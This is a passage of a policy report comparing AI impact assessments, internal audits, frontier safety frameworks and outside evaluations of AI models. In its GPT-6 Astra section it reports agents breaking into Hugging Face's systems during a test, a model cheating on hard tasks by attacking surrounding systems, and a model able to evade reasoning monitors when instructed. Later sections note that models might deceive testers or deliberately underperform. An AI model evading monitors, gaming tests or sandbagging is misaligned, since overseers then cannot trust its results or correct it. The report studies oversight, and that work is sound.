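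In one cyberattack scenario, a small criminal gang might use the model to break into hospitals. The developer would test whether the model can find and exploit flaws in software like the hospitals', then estimate how much this would help the gang and how many patients could suffer. If the risk was too high, the developer might block certain requests or allow only approved security researchers to make them, then test whether the restrictions worked.

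The developer chooses the scenarios, most of the tests and the criteria, so Metcalf and colleagues' question about who defines an impact also applies here. The compulsory list limits that choice for only four risks, and discrimination is not one of them. A developer examines discrimination only if it has first decided that discrimination is a systemic risk of its model.

The Code does better on their other test, because developers answer to the European Commission, which can demand information, obtain access to a model or order its recall. The Commission's enforcement powers started on August 2, 2026. Facebook's consultants in Myanmar had no such authority behind them.

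### Testing the claim of descent

The next table compares the Code's procedure with AI Now's plan and Canada's questionnaire.

| | AI Now's plan | Canada's questionnaire | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A public agency's use of a system | A federal department's use of a system | A model that may have thousands of uses |
| Timing | Before acquisition, then regularly | At design, before launch, then regularly | Before release or a major update, with monitoring afterwards |
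| Main harms | Bias, unfairness and loss of due process | Harm to rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation |
| Outside experts | Researchers with access to the system | Peer reviewers from Level II upwards | External evaluators, with some exceptions |
| Affected people | Can comment, and challenge the system | Can challenge decisions about themselves | Developers may consult them |
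| Who can stop it | The agency, an oversight body or a court | Senior officials at Levels III and IV | The developer or the European Commission |

All three procedures start before anyone uses the system and continue afterwards. That is weak evidence of a common origin, since almost any sensible risk assessment would do the same. An unusual shared feature would be stronger evidence, but the Code's steps don't include the most distinctive part of AI Now's plan, which let members of the public comment on a system and then challenge it. The Code does include community consultation, as one of several ways for a developer to gather information.

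The difference in subject partly explains this. A benefits office can identify the people whose claims its software will check and ask for their views. A developer of a general-purpose model can't identify and consult the people affected by every use, and anyone could be the victim of a cyberattack. But the developer could still publish its assessment before releasing the model and invite objections.

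The people involved provide a little evidence of a link. None of the four people who wrote AI Now's report is among the nine chairs and vice-chairs named on the Code's safety chapter. Two of the nine, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, co-wrote *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which cited AI Now's report, but that paper had 59 authors and these two may not have worked on the part with the citation. The Commission appointed the chairs as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking, according to their statement in ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

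Citations are more useful, at least for the earlier part of this history. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (2021) credits the idea of algorithmic impact assessments to Selbst's 2017 article and AI Now's report. Selbst reports that the European Parliament's research service based a 2019 proposal on AI Now's. AI Now's work had therefore reached EU policymakers before the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. However, according to Metcalf and colleagues, the research service's study did not make a specific recommendation.

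This makes it plausible that AI Now influenced Article 27, which has a similar purpose. But EU data protection law is another likely source. Article 27 explicitly mentions data protection impact assessments, and says the new assessment complements any that an organisation has already done. The case for AI Now's influence on Article 55 and the Code is weaker still, because it depends almost entirely on resemblance.

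In a rival account, frontier risk assessment comes from engineering. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett reviewed ten techniques from other safety-critical industries and suggested how AI companies could use them. They sorted the techniques by whether they help identify, analyse or evaluate risks. The first three steps of the Code follow the same order.

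One of their techniques is the bow tie diagram. The dangerous event, such as thieves copying a frontier model, goes in the middle. Its possible causes go on the left, perhaps a bribed employee or a flaw in the company's network, and its consequences go on the right. The assessor then adds the barriers on each side, such as background checks that make theft less likely and monitoring that limits the damage. A developer can then see which path from cause to consequence has the fewest barriers.

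Metcalf and colleagues explain that an impact assessment, such as an environmental one, compares the world with a project to the world without it. A safety engineer instead starts from a disaster and works out how it could happen and how to prevent it. The Code's scenarios and safeguards follow the engineer's approach. Frontier developers sometimes make with-and-without comparisons too, as when OpenAI's testers compared GPT-4's answers on weapons with those from a search engine. But scientists in many fields use that sort of baseline, so the practice need not have come from impact assessments.

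There is a personal link here too, since Koessler and Schuett worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation where Anderljung was also on the staff. But in their paper they were recommending techniques, which they remarked would be obvious to risk managers in other industries. This suggests that AI companies had yet to adopt many of them, so the paper is poor evidence of what the companies were already doing.

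By 2025 the Code and the companies' own policies were similar enough for METR (2025) to combine them in an example of a developer's safety framework. The example draws mainly on the Code and partly on features that existing company policies shared. Its risk assessment section covers identifying risks, then analyzing them, then deciding whether to accept them.

Three years before the Code, Article 34 of the Digital Services Act used almost the same words when it told platforms to "identify, analyse and assess" their systemic risks. The order of the Code's steps therefore doesn't settle the matter in favour of engineering, since its drafters could have taken that order from platform law, safety engineering or the general risk management standards that many industries use.

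## How did internal checks before release become safety frameworks?

Algorithmic impact assessments are mainly for organisations deciding whether to use a system. The company that builds the system has to make a similar decision before every launch, and *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed an internal audit for it. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google, including Mitchell and Gebru, who led the model cards and datasheets papers. Three years later, frontier developers began publishing safety frameworks, which also set out how a company's own staff should examine a system and when they should hold it back. The main new element was a threshold, set in advance, at which the company must act.

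### The internal audit of 2020

Outside auditors usually examine a system after launch, when it may already have harmed people, but employees can examine it while the company is still building it. Raji and colleagues asked internal auditors to measure a product against the company's own published principles, such as fairness or privacy. They knew critics considered such principles vague, but thought the principles would do until better standards existed.

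The audit has five stages.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish the product's purpose, the principles that apply and who could suffer harm | Ethical review; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who is building the product and how, and start listing possible failures | Map of the people involved; interview notes |
| Artifact collection | Gather the product team's documentation and look for gaps | Checklist; datasheets; model cards |
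| Testing | Try to make the system fail, then rank the risks | Test results; chart of ethical risks |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and recommend changes | Risk analysis; mitigation plan; design history file; summary report |

Raji and colleagues illustrated the stages with two invented projects: a photo booth that takes a picture when someone smiles and a program that screens for child abuse. During scoping, the auditors would see that the booth could do little worse than annoy or exclude customers, while a mistake by the screening program could break up a family or leave a child in danger. Raji and colleagues wanted independent experts and people from marginalised groups to take part in this review, because developers often can't see their own assumptions.

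In the mapping stage, the auditors begin a "failure modes and effects analysis", a method from safety engineering in which a team lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. For the booth, the list would include failures on people who smile differently, such as some autistic people. The auditors then collect the documents, which for the booth would include the smile detector's 2018 model card and a datasheet for the celebrity photographs used to train it. The auditors use model cards and datasheets as evidence, and can demand missing ones or write them themselves.

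Auditors also use the list of failures to decide what to test. They might give the screening program invented profiles of different families to check whether it has learned to associate race or poverty with abuse. They then rate each risk high, medium or low based on its likelihood and severity.

A launch can stop at the reflection stage. The booth might go ahead after training on more varied faces, perhaps with a consent screen for customers. The screening project "may be stalled or even cancelled". But the auditors only present their findings to the company's leaders and the product team. Raji and colleagues did not give the auditors a veto or name any result that would automatically block a launch.

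If auditors found that a model made more errors for one group than another, the engineers would still need a standard for how close the error rates had to be. Raji and colleagues recognised this gap and suggested developing ethical standards similar to the limits that safety engineers usually set on tolerable risk. They also warned that an internal audit could turn into reputation management.

### How a safety framework works

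A safety framework has four parts: a capability threshold, a test for it, a safeguard that becomes compulsory when a model crosses the threshold, and a named decision-maker. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), for example, covers "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

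Each risk category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before release for models that reach High, and during development as well for those that reach Critical.

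Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, and they give it the best tools available, since a determined attacker would try to get the same advantages. OpenAI treats the results as a minimum because someone may later find a way to make the model do more. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs further study.

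If it has, staff write a Safeguards Report listing the ways harm could occur, the protections against each and the remaining risk. The advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. The threshold determines when OpenAI must consider safeguards, but people at the company still judge whether those safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

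Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "Critical Capability Levels" in a similar way. In its September 2025 update, Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed these levels to the threats that need the strictest treatment and described how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The original policy assigned models to AI Safety Levels, which the company loosely modelled on biosafety levels. Biosafety levels require stricter precautions in laboratories that handle more dangerous germs, and the policy likewise required stronger security and safeguards for more dangerous models.

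Governments in the EU and elsewhere have started to treat these company policies as a way to hold developers to account. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of the policies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A low score may reflect missing detail in the published policy more than careless practice, but outsiders can hold a company only to what it has published. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, concluded that the frameworks have "weak teeth", partly because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide.

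### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It weakened this promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic also rewrote the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

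This change has a reasonable argument behind it: if one developer stops and its rivals continue, a less careful company may build the dangerous model anyway. But Anthropic no longer promises to pause when the race is close, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant. The Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework that includes commitments to third-party audits, but called on it to reverse a change made in version 3.0.

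OpenAI has a competition clause too, which lets it lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions make the clause easier to check, though here too the company does the assessing.

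### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

Under OpenAI's rule for Critical models, the company should "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026, OpenAI had to work out what this rule meant for Astra, a model it had not yet released.

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. In July, OpenAI was already dealing with an incident in which agents running on other models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test.

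On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in its model Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from preliminary tests and expert assessments. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, including in training.

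OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on August 18. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, partly because of the Hugging Face incident. Its largest planned training run and a significant share of the work on Astra were still on hold. If the monitoring system raised its most serious alarm, staff had 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false. If they couldn't, they had to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

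The large training run restarted on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), making it the company's first model to reach that level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks that use known software flaws. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

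In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. In tests where attackers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

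OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model went first to a limited set of organisations, with wider access due "in the coming days". The standard version refuses to write even demonstration attacks, as eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports, and at first only a group of testers could use the advanced cybersecurity features.

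Much of OpenAI's monitoring depends on reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reported that Astra had more control over that reasoning than Sol did and could sometimes evade the monitors when instructed to. Astra may never try this without instructions, but the result still weakens a safeguard that OpenAI was relying on. On September 9, the company added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

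The framework clearly affected what OpenAI did. The company acted before it was certain, accepted expensive delays and withheld the most dangerous features from most users. It is less clear whether OpenAI followed the rule as written. In the 2025 framework, it had not described Critical safeguards and had written that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. On August 18 it still described the update as future work. OpenAI could reply that it had specified its requirements in August and paused whatever fell short of them. But it wrote those requirements while some development continued, and then decided for itself that it had met them.

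OpenAI later made the process stricter. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and from there to release. The company had also begun writing safety cases and was holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Comparing the two designs

The next table compares the 2020 audit with OpenAI's framework.

| | Internal audit | Preparedness Framework |
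|---|---|---|
| Harms that count | Any breach of the company's principles, including unfairness and loss of privacy | Mass death or injury, or enormous economic damage |
| Evidence | Interviews, documents, a social impact assessment and adversarial tests | Tests of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards, and expert assessments |
| Who contributes | Auditors, product staff, independent experts and marginalised groups | Company staff and leaders, sometimes with outside specialists |
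| Who decides | The company's leaders and the product team | The company's leaders, with oversight by a board committee |
| What can stop a release | A judgement that the risks outweigh the benefits | Crossing a threshold without sufficient safeguards |

In both designs, the company makes the final decision. The framework is firmer because OpenAI published its thresholds before it knew how its models would score, so outsiders could see that Astra had crossed one. Under the 2020 audit, a company could learn that its product treated people unfairly, decide that the benefits outweighed the harm, and launch it without breaking the audit's rules. However, the audit covers far more kinds of harm and lets people outside the company help define them.

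The internal audit and the frameworks both draw on older safety practices. Raji and colleagues took failure analysis and checklists from aerospace. They took the design history file, a record of every stage of a product's development, from the medical device industry. Anthropic took its levels from biosafety. OpenAI notes that its two reports parallel ones in Anthropic's policy, and that a framework from Meta partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. None of these acknowledgements traces back to the 2020 audit.

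NVIDIA's policy has a documented connection to the ethics researchers' work. In *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), the company says it stores the results of its risk assessments in model cards. But model cards were only an input to the internal audit that Raji and colleagues proposed, and none of the document's 55 footnotes cites their work.

### Why most frameworks have no threshold for discrimination

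*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study mainly of conference papers, reports that most frameworks contain no trigger for discrimination, so no safeguard becomes compulsory if a model works worse for one racial group or systematically disadvantages Black people looking for housing or work. Silva and Oduro name NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions, and say that under NVIDIA's policy, discrimination leads to mandatory review by an independent ethics committee.

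NVIDIA's own document only partly supports this. Simkin and colleagues list "at-scale discrimination" as a possible hazard of frontier models, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation, and name two public tests for biased language. But a bad result on those tests doesn't trigger the committee's review. NVIDIA scores each model from 1 to 5 for its intended use, its capabilities and its autonomy, and the highest of the three scores determines the level of oversight. A frontier model gets a 5, and therefore a committee review, because it can do so many undefined things, whether or not it discriminates.

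A simple recommendation program for a bank would probably get a 2, because NVIDIA puts financial services at that level. Its engineers would then only have to document their test results, even if the program was biased against Black customers.

NVIDIA's more detailed assessment also gives slow harms a lower score. It scores each hazard out of 64 by multiplying its frequency by two sums. The first sum covers how long the harm lasts and how suddenly it starts, and the second covers how hard it is to detect and predict. If the bank's program often caused permanent harm that built up gradually, was hard to detect and affected customers uniformly, the harm would score 4 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1), or 20. The same harm would score 32 if it started instantly.

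Cohere's policy covers "harm in ordinary, non-malicious use", including discriminatory outcomes, according to Silva and Oduro. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use instead of focusing only on catastrophes. But NVIDIA's example shows that a company can include a harm in its policy without saying how much of it would stop a release. Cohere's framework scored 8% in the 2025 comparison, the lowest of the 12, so the policies that cover the widest range of harms are not necessarily the most developed.

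Frontier developers reply that a company can't wait for a biological attack to find out whether its model is dangerous, so it needs a rule that applies before anyone is hurt. They argue that discrimination comes in degrees and depends on how a customer uses the model, and that the developer can often measure and correct it after release. OpenAI says it set a high bar for its framework so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that it handles lesser harms through other policies and safeguards. It moved persuasion out of the framework in 2025 on these grounds.

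The reply explains why discrimination doesn't fit OpenAI's framework. The company tracks only risks that are new and whose harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy, and discrimination is an old problem whose harm usually builds up slowly. But that doesn't explain why the other policies should lack a threshold for discrimination. US employment regulators have had one since 1978. They generally see evidence of adverse impact when an employer selects people from one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. A general-purpose model has too many uses for a single figure, but a developer could set one for a particular use, such as ranking job applicants, and state what it would do if the model failed.

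## How do third-party evaluations differ from external algorithmic audits?

Under a safety framework, a company tests its own model and decides whether the model has passed. Outsiders can check the company's work in two ways. Accountability researchers and journalists developed the external audit, in which an outsider picks a product, tests it without permission and publishes the result. In a third-party evaluation, a frontier developer invites an outside organisation to test a model, usually before release and under a contract. The invited evaluator usually sees more than an external auditor but has less freedom.

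### Auditing without permission

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) gives a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica as an example of a third-party audit. ProPublica examined a program that estimated how likely criminal defendants were to reoffend, and found that it wrongly flagged a larger share of Black defendants than of White defendants as likely reoffenders. Northpointe, the company that sold the program, had not asked for the investigation.

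*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed et al., 2024) describes four stages of an audit. The auditors identify a harm to look for, choose a standard to hold the system to, run the tests, and take the results to people who might act on them. The Markup, a news organisation, often starts from tips from the public. To study how Amazon ranks products, its journalists trained a model to predict where each product would appear. To investigate targeted advertising on Facebook, they asked users to donate their data.

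Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers on auditing from 2018 to 2022 and compared them with audits by journalists, campaign groups, governments, law firms and consultancies. The academics concentrated on the testing stage. Among papers that tested a particular product, model or algorithm, 32.5% of the abstracts mentioned bias in some form and 14% mentioned accountability. Counting words is a crude measure, and the researchers did not search economics or sociology journals.

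To study algorithmic auditors, Costanza-Chock and colleagues listed 438 people at 189 organisations, interviewed ten leading figures and received 152 responses to a questionnaire. Among respondents, 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors lacked the data or technical access they needed, while no first-party auditors did. But half of the third-party auditors always published their results, while some employees and contractors said they often couldn't. Only 11 third-party auditors took part, so these percentages are rough. Methods varied widely, and only 7% of auditors used a standard framework and set of tools.

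### Evaluating by invitation

The Alignment Research Center's test of GPT-4 was an early third-party evaluation of a frontier model. Several organisations now do similar work. METR tests what models can do on their own, Apollo Research looks for signs that models deceive people, and the AI Security Institute tests models for the British government.

The evaluator typically spends a few weeks prompting an early version of the model and examining the replies. It then reports to the developer, who often includes a summary in the system card.

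Brundage and colleagues (2026) reviewed third-party evaluations as of December 2025. Most outside evaluators had only the access available to any customer. A few tested models early, and government institutes sometimes also saw a model's written reasoning or the developer's internal documents. System cards often omitted the evaluators' methods and sometimes their names. Most evaluations were done only once, and developers frequently changed their systems afterwards without giving the evaluators access again. Participation was voluntary, and only a few developers took part.

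Five of the paper's co-authors work at METR or Apollo, so part of this criticism comes from people who know the work firsthand. Their employers might also benefit if companies commissioned more audits.

Even under these conditions, the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, identified safety problems that developers fixed before release, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR has reviewed a company's reasoning as well as its models, when it examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own AI.

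### Who counts as a third party?

Researchers disagree about whether an invited evaluator is a third party. Costanza-Chock and colleagues reserve the term for auditors who have no contract with the company. By their definition, METR is a second-party auditor when it works under contract for a developer. Birhane and colleagues count anyone with such a contract as an internal auditor.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) follows an older convention that counts an auditor as a third party even if the company being audited hired it. One of its examples is the consultancy that Facebook hired to assess the company's role in Myanmar. The three papers disagree even though Raji co-wrote all of them.

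Raji, Xu and colleagues recommend looking at how an audit is arranged instead of what it is called. They think a third-party audit may work no differently from a first-party one if the company chooses and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may examine, and has to do little about the findings. The table compares the usual arrangements.

| | External audit | Third-party evaluation |
|---|---|---|
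| Choice of target | The auditor chooses, often after a complaint or tip | The developer chooses or strongly influences it |
| Timing | Usually after release | Usually before release |
| Access | The public product, public records, and data that auditors collect or users donate | Prompts to an early version, sometimes with internal documents |
| Funding | Universities, foundations and donors | Sometimes the developer; governments fund public institutes |
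| Right to publish | The auditor decides, at some legal risk | The contract sets the terms |
| Power to compel | None, unless the auditor is a regulator or wins access through a lawsuit | None, because developers take part voluntarily |

### What each can find

External auditors can ask questions that official testers have missed. The US standards institute, NIST, regularly tested face recognition programs for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. According to Raji, Xu and colleagues, it therefore overlooked errors that were up to 100 times as likely for Asian and African American people as for White men. Buolamwini and Gebru's study of commercial programs helped lead NIST to measure these differences.

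External auditors can also keep checking a product after release. Repeated audits found that Facebook was still discriminating against minority users in job and housing advertisements after it had said it would stop.

An evaluator who tests a model before release can't observe harms like these, because the public hasn't used the model yet, but can find a dangerous ability while the company still has time to act. Some evaluators can test the model with its safeguards switched off, or examine a version used only inside the company.

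Suppose a letting agency uses a chatbot to rank applicants for flats. An external auditor could send in pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the rankings. An evaluator who had tested the underlying model for help with cyberattacks six months earlier would have had no reason to run this test. But the auditor couldn't use the agency's website to find out whether the unfiltered model can write working attack software.

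### Why prompts aren't enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) explain in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* how an auditor's access limits what the auditor can conclude. They presented the paper at FAccT, and three of them worked at Apollo Research. They cited five weaknesses in algorithmic audits that Raji and her co-authors had listed. By 2024, then, people who evaluated frontier models were building on the accountability researchers' work and publishing at the same conference.

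The table shows the levels of access they distinguish.

| Access | What the auditor can use | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and replies | Standard tests and hand-written attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Any test on the model's internals, run indirectly so that the auditor can't copy the model | Almost everything that white-box access allows |
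| White-box | The whole model, including its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) | Studying its internal workings, or training it further to bring out hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as code, training data and internal test results | Tracing a fault to its cause and designing better tests |

An auditor with black-box access can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to one prompt in 100,000. An auditor who sends 10,000 random prompts has only about a 10% chance of seeing such a reply. If the public sends 10 million prompts a day, about 100 of them will get dangerous replies. A skilled auditor would choose prompts more cleverly, but would still be partly guessing. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt make a dangerous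 reply more likely.

Prompting a system also reveals little about why it behaves as it does. A refusal might come from the model itself or from a filter around it. Casper and colleagues point out that a system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still have biases in its underlying reasoning. A developer who knows the test questions can also change the system's answers to them without fixing the fault.

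While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

Black-box access can be enough to prove that a system is harmful, as it was for Buolamwini and Gebru. But failed attacks are weak evidence that a model is safe, and limited access makes that evidence even weaker. Limited access is therefore a bigger problem for third-party evaluations than for external audits that aim to expose a particular harm.

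### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusions. They write that their scheme builds on earlier field scans of algorithmic auditing, proposals based on audits in other industries, and frameworks for internal audits. This acknowledgment is direct evidence that the accountability researchers' work influenced plans for frontier auditing.

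| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Prompts to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and some internal information | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: Moderate | At least several months | Some of the model's internals, detailed safety documents and staff interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
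| 3: High | Several years | All models, and any process or decision in the company | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4: Very high | Continuous | As at level 3, plus hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

At the first level, auditors mostly accept the company's statements without checking them. They might conclude that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second level, they would repeat some of the company's own tests and check that customers are using the same model the auditors examined.

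Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as "the peak of current practices in AI" and count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits to reach it. They admit some other fields wouldn't call work at this level an audit. They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI, and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought the second level could be feasible by the middle of the year, and the top two perhaps during 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily.

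Cost is one obstacle. They estimate, very tentatively, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level and $1 million or more at the second. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

The higher levels are meant to keep auditors from drawing the wrong conclusion about a company from a correct finding about one of its systems. An auditor might correctly find that a public chatbot is safe, but the company might be running a riskier version internally or might give the chatbot a new tool the following week. A high level doesn't mean that the company is safe, since an auditor could be very confident that its safeguards are poor.

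### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Auditors who want a company to hire them again have a reason to be lenient. Raji, Xu and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors were more accurate when the government paid them from a common pool of money than when the firms they inspected paid them. Car owners who can pick their own inspectors tend to pick lenient ones. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. AI auditors probably have even more room for leniency, because people have had less time to agree on how to measure a model's dangerous abilities than how to measure exhaust fumes.

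Companies can control parts of the audits of their own AI, as two sellers of hiring software did. Pymetrics helped decide which questions its auditors would ask, and HireVue made people sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could read its audit.

Pooled funding would solve only part of the problem for frontier models, because evaluators may depend on a developer's goodwill for early access even if the developer doesn't pay them. Raji, Xu and colleagues suggest that a regulator or accreditation body could choose the auditor, which would also reduce this dependence.

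Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. They also propose cooling-off periods before former developer staff can audit or former auditors can join a developer. From the third assurance level upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit. Strict cooling-off periods could be hard to sustain while so few people have the necessary skills.

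Requiring companies to change auditors regularly has a similar drawback. A new auditor may notice things the old one missed, but lacks the old one's knowledge of the company. Raji, Xu and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether rotation helps.

Both groups of researchers also want auditors to be accredited and overseen by a body like the one that oversees American financial auditors. The US set up that body in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, which also earned consulting fees from the company, had failed to stop it overstating its profits. Raji, Xu and colleagues surveyed 13 audit systems in other fields and found accreditation wherever a company chose and paid its own third-party auditor. But when Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked people in AI auditing to rank 13 possible regulations, accrediting auditors came in the bottom three.

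### Legal protection for outsiders

External auditors also take legal risks. To gather enough data, they may have to use software that breaks a website's terms of service, and American courts have disagreed about whether this violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court ruled that research into algorithmic discrimination did not violate the Act. A journalist nevertheless told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the threat of prosecution "constantly hangs as a specter" over such work.

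Companies can also threaten lawsuits to stop research. According to Raji, Xu and colleagues, New York University researchers received a cease-and-desist order while studying Facebook's advertising. Instagram threatened legal action against the German group AlgorithmWatch, and the face recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups scrutinising it.

Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", rules that would protect people who test AI in good faith and follow established good practice. Raji, Xu and colleagues suggest that professional standards set the limits of auditors' liability. Auditors could lose their credentials if they sold a company's information to a competitor or failed to protect people's privacy.

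But rules that protect only accredited auditors could exclude the outsiders who have uncovered many of the harms. Raji, Xu and colleagues therefore want certification to be open to journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics.

### Is confidential access worth the restrictions?

Brundage and colleagues argue that nobody can judge a frontier developer properly from its public products. Companies use some systems only internally, and they have good reasons to keep details of tests of weapons-related capabilities secret. A more capable model might also deceive its testers or deliberately do badly on a test, so auditors would need more than its replies.

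Accountability researchers want confidential access too. Raji, Xu and colleagues found that every audit system they surveyed gave auditors some private information, and they consider the lack of such access the most serious weakness in AI auditing. They reject trade secrecy as a reason to refuse access, because auditors can test a system without taking a copy, as NIST already does with face recognition programs.

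Frontier developers could use similar methods by letting auditors work on company premises, or in a secure computing environment that hides the model's details from the auditor and the auditor's tests from the company. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK institute have tried such an environment, though only on small systems that weren't in public use.

The main argument against relying on confidential access is that a company can control what the auditor sees. Facebook agreed to share data with social scientists but supplied it late, incomplete and without a clear explanation of what it meant. Raji, Xu and colleagues also cite a study which found that audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews in advance. A nondisclosure agreement can also prevent an auditor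 from warning the public about a danger. External auditors avoid these problems by gathering their own evidence, but they see less.

Auditors could have both access and independence if somebody other than the developer controlled the terms. Raji, Xu and colleagues suggest that an oversight board could vet auditors for access, and that all audit reports could go into a register. A summary would be available to the public or to people who had passed a check, so a company couldn't simply hide a bad result. Brundage and colleagues would give full reports to company boards, and sometimes to regulators, and let companies publish redacted versions. They would also have auditors count it against a company if it refused access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do.

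## Do outside audits and evaluations change what companies do?

A company can ignore outside auditors, even those with good access. Most auditors can't order a company to fix a problem, so they rely on pressure from publicity, customers, regulators or the company's own staff. The clearest evidence that an audit can lead companies to improve their products comes from an early study of facial analysis software. Evidence from New York's hiring law and from evaluations of frontier models is less encouraging, partly because outsiders often can't see what a company did.

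### Naming companies in public

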